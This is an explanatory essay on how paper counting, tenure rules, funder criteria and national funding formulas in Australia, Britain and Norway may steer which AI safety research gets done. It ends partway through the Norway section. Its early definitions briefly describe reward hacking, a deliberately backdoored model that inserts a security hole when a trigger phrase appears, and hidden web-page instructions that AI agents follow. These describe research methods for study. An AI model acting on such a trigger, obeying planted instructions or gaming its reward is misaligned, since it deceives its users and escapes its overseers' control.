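# How research assessment incentives shape which AI safety work gets done

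## Who judges AI safety research, and by what measures?

Research assessment is any judgement of research, formal or informal, that affects jobs, promotion, money or standing. Examples include a reviewer's score on a paper, a tenure vote, a funder's decision on a proposal and a manager's opinion of who did the most useful work this year. AI safety research is technical work to understand and prevent harm that AI systems could do. Researchers do this work in universities, AI companies, nonprofit organisations and government institutes, and they answer to different judges in each. Scholars have studied for decades how assessment steers science in general, but far fewer have studied whether it steers AI safety research towards projects that are easy to publish and away from projects that would inform real decisions.

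### What AI safety research covers

AI safety research grew out of philosophy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that a very capable AI could threaten humanity's survival, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which turned such worries into five technical problems. The first two are preventing damaging side effects and preventing reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score by a trick its designers never intended. The third is scalable oversight, which means supervising work that people cannot check step by step. The last two are keeping the system from doing harm while it is still trying things out and making sure it behaves well in conditions unlike those of its training.

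The agenda has since widened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and sorted the field into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures. It left out policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of AI safety with that of AI ethics, a neighbouring field with its own literature. It finds that ethics papers focus on bias, fairness and effects on workers, while catastrophic risk, attacks on models and most work on models' inner mechanisms belong to safety. The boundary is not sharp, though. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics,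 and 77 of them identified with more than one research area. Any count of safety papers therefore depends on how the person counting defines the field.

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model. A typical project trains a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break up a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. The researcher then looks for a feature that is active when the model writes something false, and switches it off to see whether the falsehoods stop. Adversarial robustness research tests how well a model behaves on inputs designed to make it fail. A researcher might hide instructions in a web page, count how often an AI agent that reads the page follows them, and repeat the test with a defence in place.

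A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In an uplift study, for example, beginners attempt a harmless stand-in for one step of a biological attack, half with the model's help and half without. The difference in their success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps. A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait so they can study the trait and its remedies, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. For example, researchers could train a model to write sound code unless a certain phrase appears, in which case it inserts a security hole, and then test whether ordinary safety training removes this behavior.

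Any of these can lead to a paper, and each paper takes up one line on a CV, but their costs differ widely. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed estimated that computational work costs under $1,000 per paper. Another had a full proposal for a neuroscience-based study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant.

### The paper, the person, the project and the institution

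Peer reviewers, who are other researchers in the field, judge submitted papers and advise whether to publish them. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has its reviewers weigh quality, clarity, significance and originality. Under its guidelines, quality means that the work is technically sound and the evidence supports the claims (NeurIPS, 2026). Significance depends partly on whether researchers or practitioners are likely to use the results. Authors may also submit work as "use-inspired" if the problem it addresses comes from needs that people outside the conference already have.

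Employers judge individual researchers at hiring, tenure (the decision to make an academic post permanent) and promotion. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) covers the criteria in 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries. With countries weighted by their number of researchers, 92% of policies included quantitative measures of research output and 77% included qualitative ones. Success in winning funding appeared in 79%, the number of publications in 61% and societal impact in 53%. Times Higher Education's *Global South professorial promotions 'rely too much on metrics'* reports that 86% of institutions in the Global South have publication numbers in their policies, compared with 40% in the Global North. These figures cover all disciplines, and they show which criteria policies include, not how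 much weight committees give them. A university can list publication numbers alongside teaching and service without practising output counting, meaning assessment based largely on the number of publications, sometimes weighted by venue or citations.

Much of the judgement of research is never written into policy. A doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about an advisor who mainly wanted better scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The student planned to work the questions that mattered into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. This is one person's account, and survey respondents overall rated career and publication pressure as minor obstacles to research with human participants, well below lack of time and money.

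Funders judge projects, usually before they start. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has two formal criteria, intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). In practice, many of its staff give merit more weight. The National Science Board (2025), which governs the NSF, reported that 61% of staff who answered a survey gave more weight to intellectual merit, 34% weighed the two equally and 5% gave more weight to broader impacts. Funders that specialise in AI safety tend to give relevance higher priority. For its *Safety Research Grants*, the AI company Thinking Machines judges first how directly a proposal addresses important problems in model safety, then whether the project is feasible, whether its metrics capture what they are meant to, and how easily others could apply the method. The AI Safety Fund (AISF) requires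 that work apply directly to frontier models, the most capable ones, but it also considers applicants' previous publications.

Governments and ranking organisations judge the institution. Performance-based funding is a national system that divides money among universities according to measured or reviewed research results, which gives a university a reason to judge its staff by the same criteria. According to Lim and colleagues, research managers compete for outside recognition, which often brings money and often depends on university rankings that they consider flawed, and this competition affects whom they recruit, keep and promote. Unusually, an accepted paper can count at every level. It has passed review, it lengthens its author's CV, it strengthens the next grant application and it may be included in the research the university submits for assessment.

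### Why the conference paper is the main currency

Researchers in most disciplines treat the journal article as the final version of their work, but computer scientists, including machine-learning researchers, often stop at the conference paper and never write a journal version. In *Conferences vs. journals in computer science* (2015), Vrettas and Sanderson analysed a list of publication venues that the organisers of Australia's national research assessment drew up in 2010. They counted 1,952 conferences across all academic fields, of which 1,489 (76%) were in computer science. Engineering came next with 12%.

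Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Journals*, explain the preference for conferences over journals partly by industry, since companies can take in a year's main results at one event and spend heavily on supporting it. Researchers also get quick feedback and find new collaborators by meeting in person. Deadlines are fixed, so authors know when to expect a decision. In 2026 the main review period for NeurIPS ran from 29 May to 25 June. By the time a slow journal review ends, the models a paper studies could easily have been replaced.

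Only a few of these conferences confer prestige on the papers they accept. Vrettas and Sanderson compared citations to some 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers. A few elite conferences had the highest average citation rate of any kind of venue, but conference papers as a whole were cited no more often than journal papers. The computer scientists Moshe Vardi and Lance Fortnow complained as early as 2009 about the quality of conference reviewing and the effect of deadlines and page limits.

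Committees outside computer science do not always know how much the field values conference papers. In a 1999 memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, objected that counting journal articles overlooks much of what computer scientists achieve. Its newer guidance, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), still explains that papers at selective conferences rank on par with journal articles or above them. Swarthmore College's computer science department sends that guidance to the college's tenure committee to help it read a candidate's file, according to the department's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*. Amato and colleagues also warn against comparing raw paper counts across subfields, because a doctorate yields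 two or three papers in some areas, while students in others may publish several a year.

Tapolcai and colleagues describe how conflicting research measures force young computer scientists in Hungary to choose early between journal articles, which they need for a doctorate and grants at home, and papers at leading conferences, which they need for a career abroad. The rules have begun to change. In 2026, papers at highly ranked conferences became one of the indicators in the funding contract of HUN-REN, the country's network of public research institutes.

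The same authors also offer a clear specimen of a venue-weighted count, which they devised to sort researchers for their analysis. It uses the CORE ranking, an Australian-run list that grades computing conferences from A\* down to C:

A\*-equivalent papers = A\* + A/3 + B/6 + C/9 + unranked/15

The divisor of 3 is based on the relative scarcity of A\* papers. About 6% of conference papers appear at A\* venues and 17% at venues graded A or better, a ratio of nearly three. A researcher reaches a score of 3, the threshold for "rising", with three A\* papers, nine A papers or forty-five unranked ones. The formula gives every co-author full credit for a paper, whereas fractional counting would divide the credit among them. It also has no term for how much a paper reports, so an author could raise the score by salami-slicing (splitting one body of results into several thinner papers), as long as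 venues of the same grade accepted them.

### Yardsticks in four workplaces

Tenure committees and national funding formulas matter mostly to people in universities. Elsewhere a researcher may go years without applying for a grant, or may do important work that never appears in public. Employers differ, but the usual arrangements look like this:

| Researcher's workplace | What counts most | Who judges | How often |
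|---|---|---|---|
| University | Papers at leading conferences, citations, grants; also teaching and service | Peer reviewers, funders, hiring and promotion committees | At each conference deadline and grant round; at hiring, tenure and promotion, years apart |
| AI company | Value to the company's models, products and release decisions; publications where the company permits them | Managers and colleagues | Usually once or twice a year, with informal reviews in between |
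| Nonprofit | Delivery of the funded project, usefulness to the field, standing among experts | The organisation's leaders and its funders | Mainly when a grant ends or comes up for renewal |
| Government institute | Sound tests and advice that officials can use; technical credibility | Managers and senior officials | Usually yearly, and when the government reviews the institute's budget or mandate |

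The length of a grant affects what a researcher can attempt. Thinking Machines supports a project for up to six months, whereas Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, offers one to three years and up to $5 million. Reputation can also matter before anyone reads a proposal. The nonprofit FAR.AI, according to its *Grantmaking* page, considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. Many people also answer to more than one set of judges at once. Amato and colleagues note that computing faculty may hold a second post outside the university, and that students and faculty often spend time in industry and government laboratories.

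### What makes research relevant to a decision

Decision-relevant research is work whose result could change a specific choice, such as releasing a model, adopting a safeguard, funding a line of research or writing a rule. Applying this definition requires naming the choice, the person who will make it, and a result that would lead that person to choose differently. The exact counterpart in decision theory is the value of information, which is the expected outcome of choosing after seeing the result minus the expected outcome of choosing without it. This value is zero if every possible result leads to the same choice, however interesting the result is.

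Suppose a company has committed to hold back any model that gives beginners substantial help with biological weapons, and runs an uplift study a month before a planned release. If the study finds substantial help, the company has to delay or strengthen its safeguards; otherwise it can go ahead with the release. Bengio and colleagues note that risk assessments of this general kind decide whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. By contrast, a study that works out, neuron by neuron, how a tiny network learned to add numbers could be elegant, correct and a strong candidate for a top conference, but no developer or regulator would do anything different next month because of its results, whatever they were.

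The second study still has some value. Scalable oversight was a largely hypothetical problem in 2016, when no AI system did work that people badly needed help to check. Ten years later, Bengio and colleagues list verifying AI overseers among the urgent priorities, because developers now use AI to supervise AI, including in safety evaluations. Anyone who had required the early work to inform an immediate decision would have cut it. Relevance is therefore often a more useful standard for a research portfolio (how a field divides its effort among topics and methods) than for a single paper. A portfolio needs some work that no one has a use for yet, though how much is debatable.

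Relevance is also a judgement about which decisions are important, how likely each result is, and how soon the choice will come up, and informed people disagree on all three. Trained assessors find relevance hard to judge. In the National Science Board's survey, 96% of staff said it was clear how to assess a proposal's intellectual merit, but only 53% said the same of its broader impacts. A funder can ask applicants to explain how their work is relevant. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund favours projects with a "theory of change", a concrete account of how the work would reduce risk, though it will also back projects with vaguer accounts. But an applicant can write a persuasive theory of change for a project that never influences anyone.

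Research can be both publishable and relevant. A carefully designed uplift study can pass peer review and settle a release decision, though plenty of work does neither. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism community, argues that writing papers forces researchers to state concrete problems and show concrete solutions, which a young field badly needs. One commenter replied that people who must publish will concentrate on whatever current systems allow and on subproblems they can finish quickly. Another, who kept a list of worthwhile safety projects, had found that some suited academia very well and others hardly at all.

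## Why would counting papers change what researchers do?

The commenter who expected people under pressure to publish to choose quick subproblems was describing a deliberate choice. An economic model of that choice predicts a more abrupt change than most people would guess. Counting papers can also change a field even if none of its members respond to it, because researchers whose habits produce long publication lists are more likely to stay and train the next generation. Deadlines further encourage small, safe projects. All of this theory is about work or science in general, so it can show that an effect is possible, but not how large it is in AI safety.

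### Rewarding one task takes effort from another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

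A version for researchers needs only a few symbols. Let e1 be effort on work that the assessment measures, such as papers, and e2 effort on work that it misses, such as maintaining testing software or advising a regulator. The reward for each unit of measured work is b. The private value of each unit of the rest is v, which might come from curiosity, conscience or the gratitude of colleagues. C is the personal cost of working, which depends on total effort and rises more and more steeply. The researcher maximises

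b·e1 + v·e2 − C(e1 + e2)

If total effort is fixed at T, then e2 equals T − e1, and the first two terms sum to v·T + (b − v)·e1. If b exceeds v, every hour the researcher moves from unmeasured to measured work adds b − v without increasing total effort, so the researcher moves all of them. The size of b then determines only how much the researcher works in total.

Suppose v is 1 and C is half the square of total effort, so the marginal cost of effort equals total effort. With b at 0.9, the researcher puts 1 unit of effort into unmeasured work and writes no papers. With b at 1.1, the researcher puts 1.1 units into papers and does no unmeasured work. An employer who could see only total effort would think the incentive had produced a 10% improvement.

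Real people are less extreme. The jump depends on assuming that an hour of work is equally taxing whatever the researcher spends it on, and that neither kind of work gets duller or less valuable with repetition. Using a similar model, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of the kind they consider is a fixed wage with no bonus for the measured task. Their worker has no preference between the tasks, so even a tiny bonus would draw all effort away from the unmeasured one. But the fixed wage gets work done only because they also assume that people enjoy working up to a point and, within that limit, will do what the employer asks.

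The result softens when the two kinds of work are complements, meaning that doing one makes the other easier. To see this, replace the cost function with (e1² + e2²)/2 + k·e1·e2, where k, between −1 and 1, sets how far effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. As long as both efforts are positive, the best choice of unmeasured effort is

e2 = (v − k·b)/(1 − k²)

If b doubles from 1 to 2 while v stays at 1, the effect on unmeasured effort depends on k. When k is 0.5, the tasks compete, and unmeasured effort falls from 0.67 to zero. When k is −0.5, the tasks complement each other, and unmeasured effort rises from 2 to 2.67. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore advise stronger rewards for the measured task when it helps the unmeasured one, and weaker rewards when the two compete.

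Writing papers probably helps with some kinds of safety work and takes time away from others. Someone who publishes a dangerous-capability evaluation has to document the code, and can then give the test to a developer with little extra work. But writing papers doesn't help a researcher give confidential advice about an unreleased model, and it takes up time they could spend on that advice.

There is some direct evidence from universities that incentives can change both how people divide their time and who does the work. In *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, De Philippis (2021) used a natural experiment that strengthened faculty members' incentives to do research, and found that professors moved effort from teaching to research. The stricter requirements also led weaker researchers to leave. They tended to be weaker teachers too, so their departure offset some of the harm to teaching.

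### Poor methods can spread without anyone choosing them

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modelled only this kind of selection, simulating 100 laboratories whose members never cheat or respond to incentives. The laboratories differ in their methods. Each has a level of effort, from 1 to 100, representing the care it takes to avoid false positives (findings that support an untrue hypothesis). Each also has a level of power, the probability of detecting a true effect, and a rate at which it repeats other people's studies instead of testing new ideas.

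Care takes time. The chance that a laboratory with effort e starts a new study in a given period is 1 − 0.2·log10(e). Its false-positive rate is W/(1 + (1 − W)·e), where W is its power. One hypothesis in ten is true, and only positive results on new hypotheses are publishable. These formulas are enough to work out what a laboratory gains by being careless, with power held at 0.8 and no replication:

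| Effort | Chance of starting a study per period | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 periods | Share of published findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.63 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The careless laboratory gains twice over, since it runs more studies and more of them "work".

After each period, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the most accumulated rewards founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory copies its parent's methods, with occasional small random changes. In real life, this copying happens when doctoral students set up their own groups or when researchers imitate successful peers.

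Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of their simulation 50 times, for a million periods each time. When they held effort fixed and let power evolve, power and the false-positive rate both climbed towards 100%, until every study supported its hypothesis. They considered this unrealistic, because reviewers can check some aspects of power. When they held power fixed and let effort evolve, effort collapsed and false findings came to dominate the literature.

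Replication did not stop rigour from declining in the model. Effort fell even when a laboratory lost 100 times the value of a finding if someone else failed to replicate it, and making half of all studies replications only slowed the decline. With enough replication, careful laboratories scored higher on average than careless ones, but a few careless laboratories escaped detection and had the highest scores of all. Those few matter more than the average because the model lets the top scorer in each draw pass on its methods.

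Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error. In the original program, a laboratory's own replication rate didn't affect what it studied. With the error fixed, replication first rose to nearly 100% of studies, because replications were certain to be published and laboratories could do them carelessly. Replication, supposedly a check on careless work, became the easiest way to produce it for a while. Once effort had fallen far enough, careless new findings brought greater rewards and replication declined again. The model's main conclusion still held.

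Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, despite decades of complaints from statisticians. Selection, as in the model, would explain the persistently low power, but so would the cost of recruiting more participants. The model also leaves out much of what protects rigour. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many committees try to judge quality, and that peer esteem can reward careful work. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, point out that some journals now welcome negative results, which the original model treated as almost unpublishable. In a later variant, laboratories can also invest in theory to find hypotheses that are more likely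 to be true, and high rigour can then return even without replication.

For selection to favour careless work, that work must be quicker or easier to publish than careful work, and publication lists must influence who gets the jobs. Selection does not strictly require individual researchers to produce more and more, though people often take the theory to imply that they do. *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) tested that premise and did not confirm it once credit was shared among co-authors. In AI safety, the counterpart of a false positive might be a defence that stops every attack its inventors tried but fails against the next one. A group that tests each defence for a week will have more to publish than one that spends three months trying to break each of its own. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reviewers who can also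 cut corners.

### Three papers in three years

Neither model so far includes a deadline. To see how one could matter, suppose a researcher faces a review after three years and needs three published papers to pass. A quick project takes half a year, has a 0.6 chance of publication and is worth 1 unit to decision-makers. A slow project takes a year and a half, has a 0.4 chance of publication and is worth 6 units. A project is worth the same whether or not a journal or conference accepts it, and one project's acceptance doesn't affect another's chances.

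Three plans fill the time exactly.

| Plan | Chance of passing | Worth to decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Six quick projects | 0.82 | 6 |
| Three quick, one slow | 0.39 | 9 |
| Two slow projects | 0 | 12 |

With six quick projects, the researcher fails only if two or fewer succeed. The probability that none succeed is 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.004. The probability that exactly one succeeds is 6 × 0.6 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.037, and the probability that exactly two succeed is 15 × 0.6² × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.138. These add up to 0.179, so the researcher has a 0.82 chance of passing.

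The mixed plan succeeds if all three quick projects are published, or if exactly two of them and the slow one are. The first outcome has probability 0.6³ = 0.216. For the second, the probability that exactly two quick projects are published is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and multiplying by the slow project's 0.4 chance of publication gives about 0.173. The plan's total chance of success is therefore about 0.39. Two slow projects can yield at most two papers, so a researcher who chooses them is certain to fail.

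The plan that is best for the career is therefore worth half as much as the plan that is best for decision-makers. A conscientious researcher might accept some risk of failing the review to do more useful work. Suppose the researcher values passing the review as much as R units of worth. Two slow projects are best if R is below about 7.3, six quick ones are best if R is above that, and the mixed plan is never best. As in the model of diverted effort, a small change in the stakes can switch all of the researcher's work from slow projects to quick ones, or the reverse.

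The time slow projects take matters more here than their lower odds of publication. Even if every slow project were certain to be published, two of them would produce only two papers, and the mixed plan would pass with probability 0.65, still below the quick plan's 0.82. Requiring only one paper would make a much larger difference, giving the mixed plan a 0.96 chance of passing and the two slow projects a 0.64 chance. Counting each slow paper as three would also give the slow plan a 0.64 chance, though quick projects would remain the safer option.

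The loss to decision-makers depends on made-up figures for what each project is worth. A slow project takes as long as three quick ones, so if it were worth less than 3 units, quick work would be better for everyone and the review would do no harm. The loss also depends on the assumption that unpublished work keeps its full worth. If decision-makers learned only from published papers, the expected worth would be 3.6 for six quick projects and 4.8 for two slow ones, a much smaller gap.

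The researcher in the example also commits to a plan at the start. Someone who got reviewers' decisions immediately could begin with three quick projects and switch to a slow one if all three were accepted. This would keep the chance of passing at 0.82 and raise the expected worth from 6 to about 6.6. Whether real deadlines shift behaviour in this way is an empirical question.

### A failed project can look like idleness

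Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, give a reason why even far-sighted committees would not simply forgive researchers whose ambitious projects fail. Other scientists see a researcher's results, but usually not how hard the researcher worked or how risky the project was. If three years' work produces nothing, they often can't tell whether the researcher attempted something difficult or did very little.

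In one model, each scientist chooses how much effort to make and how much risk to take. Riskier projects are more likely to produce nothing publishable, but more valuable when they succeed. If the scientific community rewarded everyone equally, nobody would have a reason to work hard, so it has to give more to people who publish. But rewarding publication penalises anyone whose risky project fails. The community could compensate by giving enormous rewards for major discoveries, but scientists would then face a high chance of ending up with very little, and they dislike that more than they value the extra progress. The community therefore prefers a flatter reward scheme, which leads scientists to choose safer projects. In one numerical example, this scheme produces about 19% less scientific value than the most productive scheme would.

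Gross and Bergstrom's proof that researchers take too little risk covers only the case where effort affects nothing but the chance of publication, although a richer numerical example gives the same result. They also assume that scientists are all alike and do one project each, whereas a real researcher can run a safe project alongside a risky one. Their result depends on effort being hidden. If the community could observe effort, it could reward honest failures, and the bias against risk would disappear. A manager who sees a team's work every week is better placed to do this than a tenure committee reading a CV.

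### The case for counting

The same model also gives a reason to measure output. A department that ignored results would protect ambitious and idle people equally. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage has the same weakness, because it relies on people being willing to do the unmeasured work without a bonus. Counting is also easier than judging quality. Smaldino and McElreath concede that numbers give busy evaluators a clear comparison, while judging the quality of someone's research takes time and expertise.

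Expert judgement has biases of its own. In *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) studied Spain's former national promotion exams, where evaluators were assigned at random, to measure how knowing an evaluator affected a candidate's chances. They found that having a co-author or doctoral adviser on the committee helped a candidate as much as an extra standard deviation of research output. Candidates promoted through such close ties had worse research records than others who were promoted. Weaker ties had a smaller effect, and the people they helped were more productive later, so some of what looks like favouritism is useful private knowledge, which a strict count of papers would remove along with the real favouritism.

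Better evidence that measures can help comes from the Science Citation Index, the first systematic citation database, which appeared in 1963. For technical reasons, it covered citations made in 1961 but not in 1962 or 1963, and it left out many journals. *Measuring Science* (Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2024) uses these gaps to compare citations that hiring committees could look up ("visible") with similar ones they could not ("invisible"). By 1969, a scientist who ranked 10 percentiles higher in visible citations was in a department ranked 2.5 percentiles higher on average. For invisible citations, the difference was only 0.6 percentiles.

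Highly cited scientists in lower-ranked departments benefited most. These "hidden stars" were more likely to be women and had, on average, attended less prestigious universities. Visible citations helped people move to better departments far away but not nearby, which suggests that committees learned from the index about scientists they would otherwise have missed. The index may also have given recognised scientists a further advantage, since ranking 10 percentiles higher in visible citations made a scientist 19% more likely to receive an NSF grant.

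This supports using citation data more strongly than it supports counting papers. As citations became more closely associated with the rank of a scientist's department, publication counts became 46% less predictive of that rank. Citations also show whether other scientists used the work, but not whether it informed a decision.

Rewarding publication also gives researchers a reason to show their work. In *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, the economist Paul David argues that rapid, wide disclosure lets others discard unreliable findings and build on the ones they confirm. A company may use a confidential evaluation to decide whether to release a model, but if the test was flawed, nobody outside the company can notice.

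## Do researchers publish more, choose easier venues or split their work when papers are counted?

If paying for papers leads researchers to put more effort into them, output should rise when a government starts to pay, and it should rise fastest where papers are easiest to publish. Several countries have tied university funding to publications since the 1980s, and their records are the closest available test of this. No government designed its scheme as an experiment, so every result depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the scheme.

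### Australia's price per paper

Australian universities began reporting their publications to the government in 1993, and in 1995 the government added publication counts to the formula that divided research money among them. According to Butler's *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (2004), officials cut an early list of 22 eligible kinds of publication to four. A university then earned one unit for a refereed journal article, a book chapter or a refereed conference paper, and five units for a book. A paper in *Nature* earned the same as one in an obscure journal. Each unit brought a university A$761 in 1996, A$1,089 in 2000 and A$3,307 in 2002, after the government put much more money through such formulas.

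At first, in the 1990s, only about 5% of universities' operating grants went through the formula, and in 1996 publications determined an eighth of that. But many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had "earned" it, according to *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (Butler, 2003). The formula could therefore matter a good deal to an individual researcher.

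In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler reported that Australia's share of the papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of selected journals, rose by 25% in a decade. To see where the extra papers were published, Butler later sorted the journals into four groups by average citations per paper and tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group.

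| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Butler checked other explanations. New universities had joined the sector, but they accounted for less than a third of the growth. Staff numbers had risen, but no faster than before. The most persuasive check was a comparison with Australian researchers outside the universities, to whom the formula did not apply. Hospitals, government research agencies and the national science organisation, CSIRO, showed no turning point when the universities did.

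The rise in indexed papers may still overstate the rise in research. Auditors accepted indexed journals without question, but universities had to prove that any other journal used peer review before they could claim an article in it. Some of the growth could therefore have come from researchers sending indexed journals papers that they would otherwise have published in unindexed ones.

### Did Australian research get worse?

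Butler's 2003 article argued that Australia was publishing more but having less impact. In a ranking of 11 wealthy countries by relative citation impact, Australia fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place was still widening. For years afterwards, people cited Australia as a warning against counting publications.

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, redid the analysis with longer time series and rejected that conclusion. They found that Australia's share of research output and the quality of its research both improved after the reforms, so its total impact rose greatly. They also had trouble finding Butler's decline when they reconstructed the original data. They concluded that if funding by output affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

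Some of the disagreement could arise because total impact can rise while average impact falls. Suppose Australian universities start with 100 papers in each quarter of the journals, ranked by citations, that world output stays constant, and that papers in the four quarters receive 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations each. The 400 papers then receive 1,500 citations, an average of 3.75. After the increases Butler measured, the universities have 128, 115, 155 and 200 papers, which receive 1,994 citations, an average of 3.3. It is hard to call this a decline, because total citations have risen by a third and the universities have 28 more papers in the best-cited quarter of journals.

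This arithmetic doesn't fully reconcile the two sides, because van den Besselaar and colleagues hold that quality rose as well as volume. According to Butler, Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993, the year universities started reporting their publications and two years before the formula included them, so the formula can hardly have caused that drop. Butler blamed a broader "culture of evaluation", which could have begun earlier, but nobody can date its start precisely enough to test its effects. A longer series includes more of the other changes that affect a country's research, so a later recovery doesn't prove that the formula was harmless.

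Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compared the two conclusions and asked why they conflicted. Loet Leydesdorff, in *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"*, recalled an earlier dispute over whether British science was in decline. Leydesdorff thought the decline was an artefact of two choices analysts had made. Fractional counting gave Britain less credit as its researchers collaborated more with foreigners, and a fixed set of journals missed new areas of research.

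Both sides in the Australian dispute accept that output rose. Butler's comparison with hospitals and government laboratories is also good evidence that the formula shifted university publishing towards less-cited journals during the 1990s. The evidence does not support the stronger and better-known claim that paying for papers made Australian research worse.

### Britain's deadlines

Every few years, British universities submit selected work to expert panels, one for each discipline, in an exercise now called the Research Excellence Framework (REF). The panels' grades affect university funding, but Britain has never paid by the paper. *Performance-based research funding* (Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules for the 2014 round. A university chose which staff to enter and usually submitted up to four outputs for each, all from 2008 to 2013. The panels graded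 the work from one star to four, and work with only one or two stars earned no funding. A fifth paper therefore helped the university only if it was better than one of the other four, but a researcher with only three papers as the deadline approached had a strong reason to finish another.

*Short-term incentives of research evaluations* (Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers. Those published just before an assessment deadline received substantially fewer citations than those published just after, and appeared in venues with lower impact factors (the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers). The pattern reversed abruptly after each deadline. The study covered the 1996, 2001, 2008 and 2014 deadlines, according to Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows*. Researchers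 also published more papers before the deadlines, and those papers were more likely to be retracted. Papers published after the deadlines varied more in quality, which is consistent with researchers taking more risks.

The work universities submit is bunched in the same way. In Times Higher Education's *In response*, a researcher who analysed arts and humanities submissions to the 2014 exercise reported that about 25% of outputs dated from the final year and about 10% from the first. An even spread over six years would put about 17% in each. But universities choose what to submit, and may simply prefer their staff's newest work.

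A rush before a deadline can lower quality, but strategic timing could produce some of the same pattern without anyone doing worse research. A researcher who already has four good papers gains nothing by publishing a fifth in December and might hold it until January, when it counts towards the next round. Papers published just after the deadline would then look better because researchers had saved them up. Natural cycles of work are a less likely explanation, because the same researchers published more steadily in years they spent outside Britain. Groen-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that several factors contribute and conclude that deadlines probably discourage investment in quality and in long-term topics.

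Deadlines could change when papers are published without changing how many papers researchers write over a whole cycle. To measure the total effect, Banal-Estañol and colleagues compared 81 British universities with American ones, which face no such exercise. They used a method called synthetic control, which matches each British university with a weighted mix of American universities that had a very similar publication record from 2001 to 2008. The difference between the university and its matched mix from 2009 to 2014 is the estimated effect of the REF. The comparison covers only economics and business, and because Britain already had an assessment system, it measures the effect of moving to a stronger one.

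The average British department published about 41 more papers over the six years than its American counterpart, and nearly half of the difference arose in 2014. Publications in top journals did not increase significantly over the whole period, though they were significantly higher in 2013 and 2014. Neither total papers per author nor top-journal papers per author changed significantly. British departments also had more authors, which suggests they responded to the stronger incentive mainly by hiring.

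Hiring is a real response to output counting, but not the one critics fear. A department that recruits a productive economist from abroad gains publications, even though economists worldwide write no more. The gains were also uneven. Universities in the Russell Group, 24 research-intensive institutions, published about 39 more papers per department in top journals than their American twins. The other universities published about 6 more per department than their twins, a difference that was not statistically significant.

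The increase in top-journal papers in 2013 and 2014 does not necessarily contradict Groen-Xu and colleagues' finding that quality falls before deadlines. Their study compares British papers from different years across all disciplines, while the other compares British departments with American ones in one area of the social sciences. A department can also hire people who publish in leading journals and still have staff who rush out a weak fourth paper.

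### Norway's weighted points

Norway designed its scheme to avoid Australia's supposed mistake. Its points system, first used to distribute money in 2006, gave one point for an article in an ordinary journal and three for one in a leading journal. Leading journals could account for no more than a fifth of a subject's publications. The scheme also used fractional counting, so if an ordinary article had four authors, each brought in a quarter of a point. According to Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues' *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (2014), the scheme governed about 2% of university funding.

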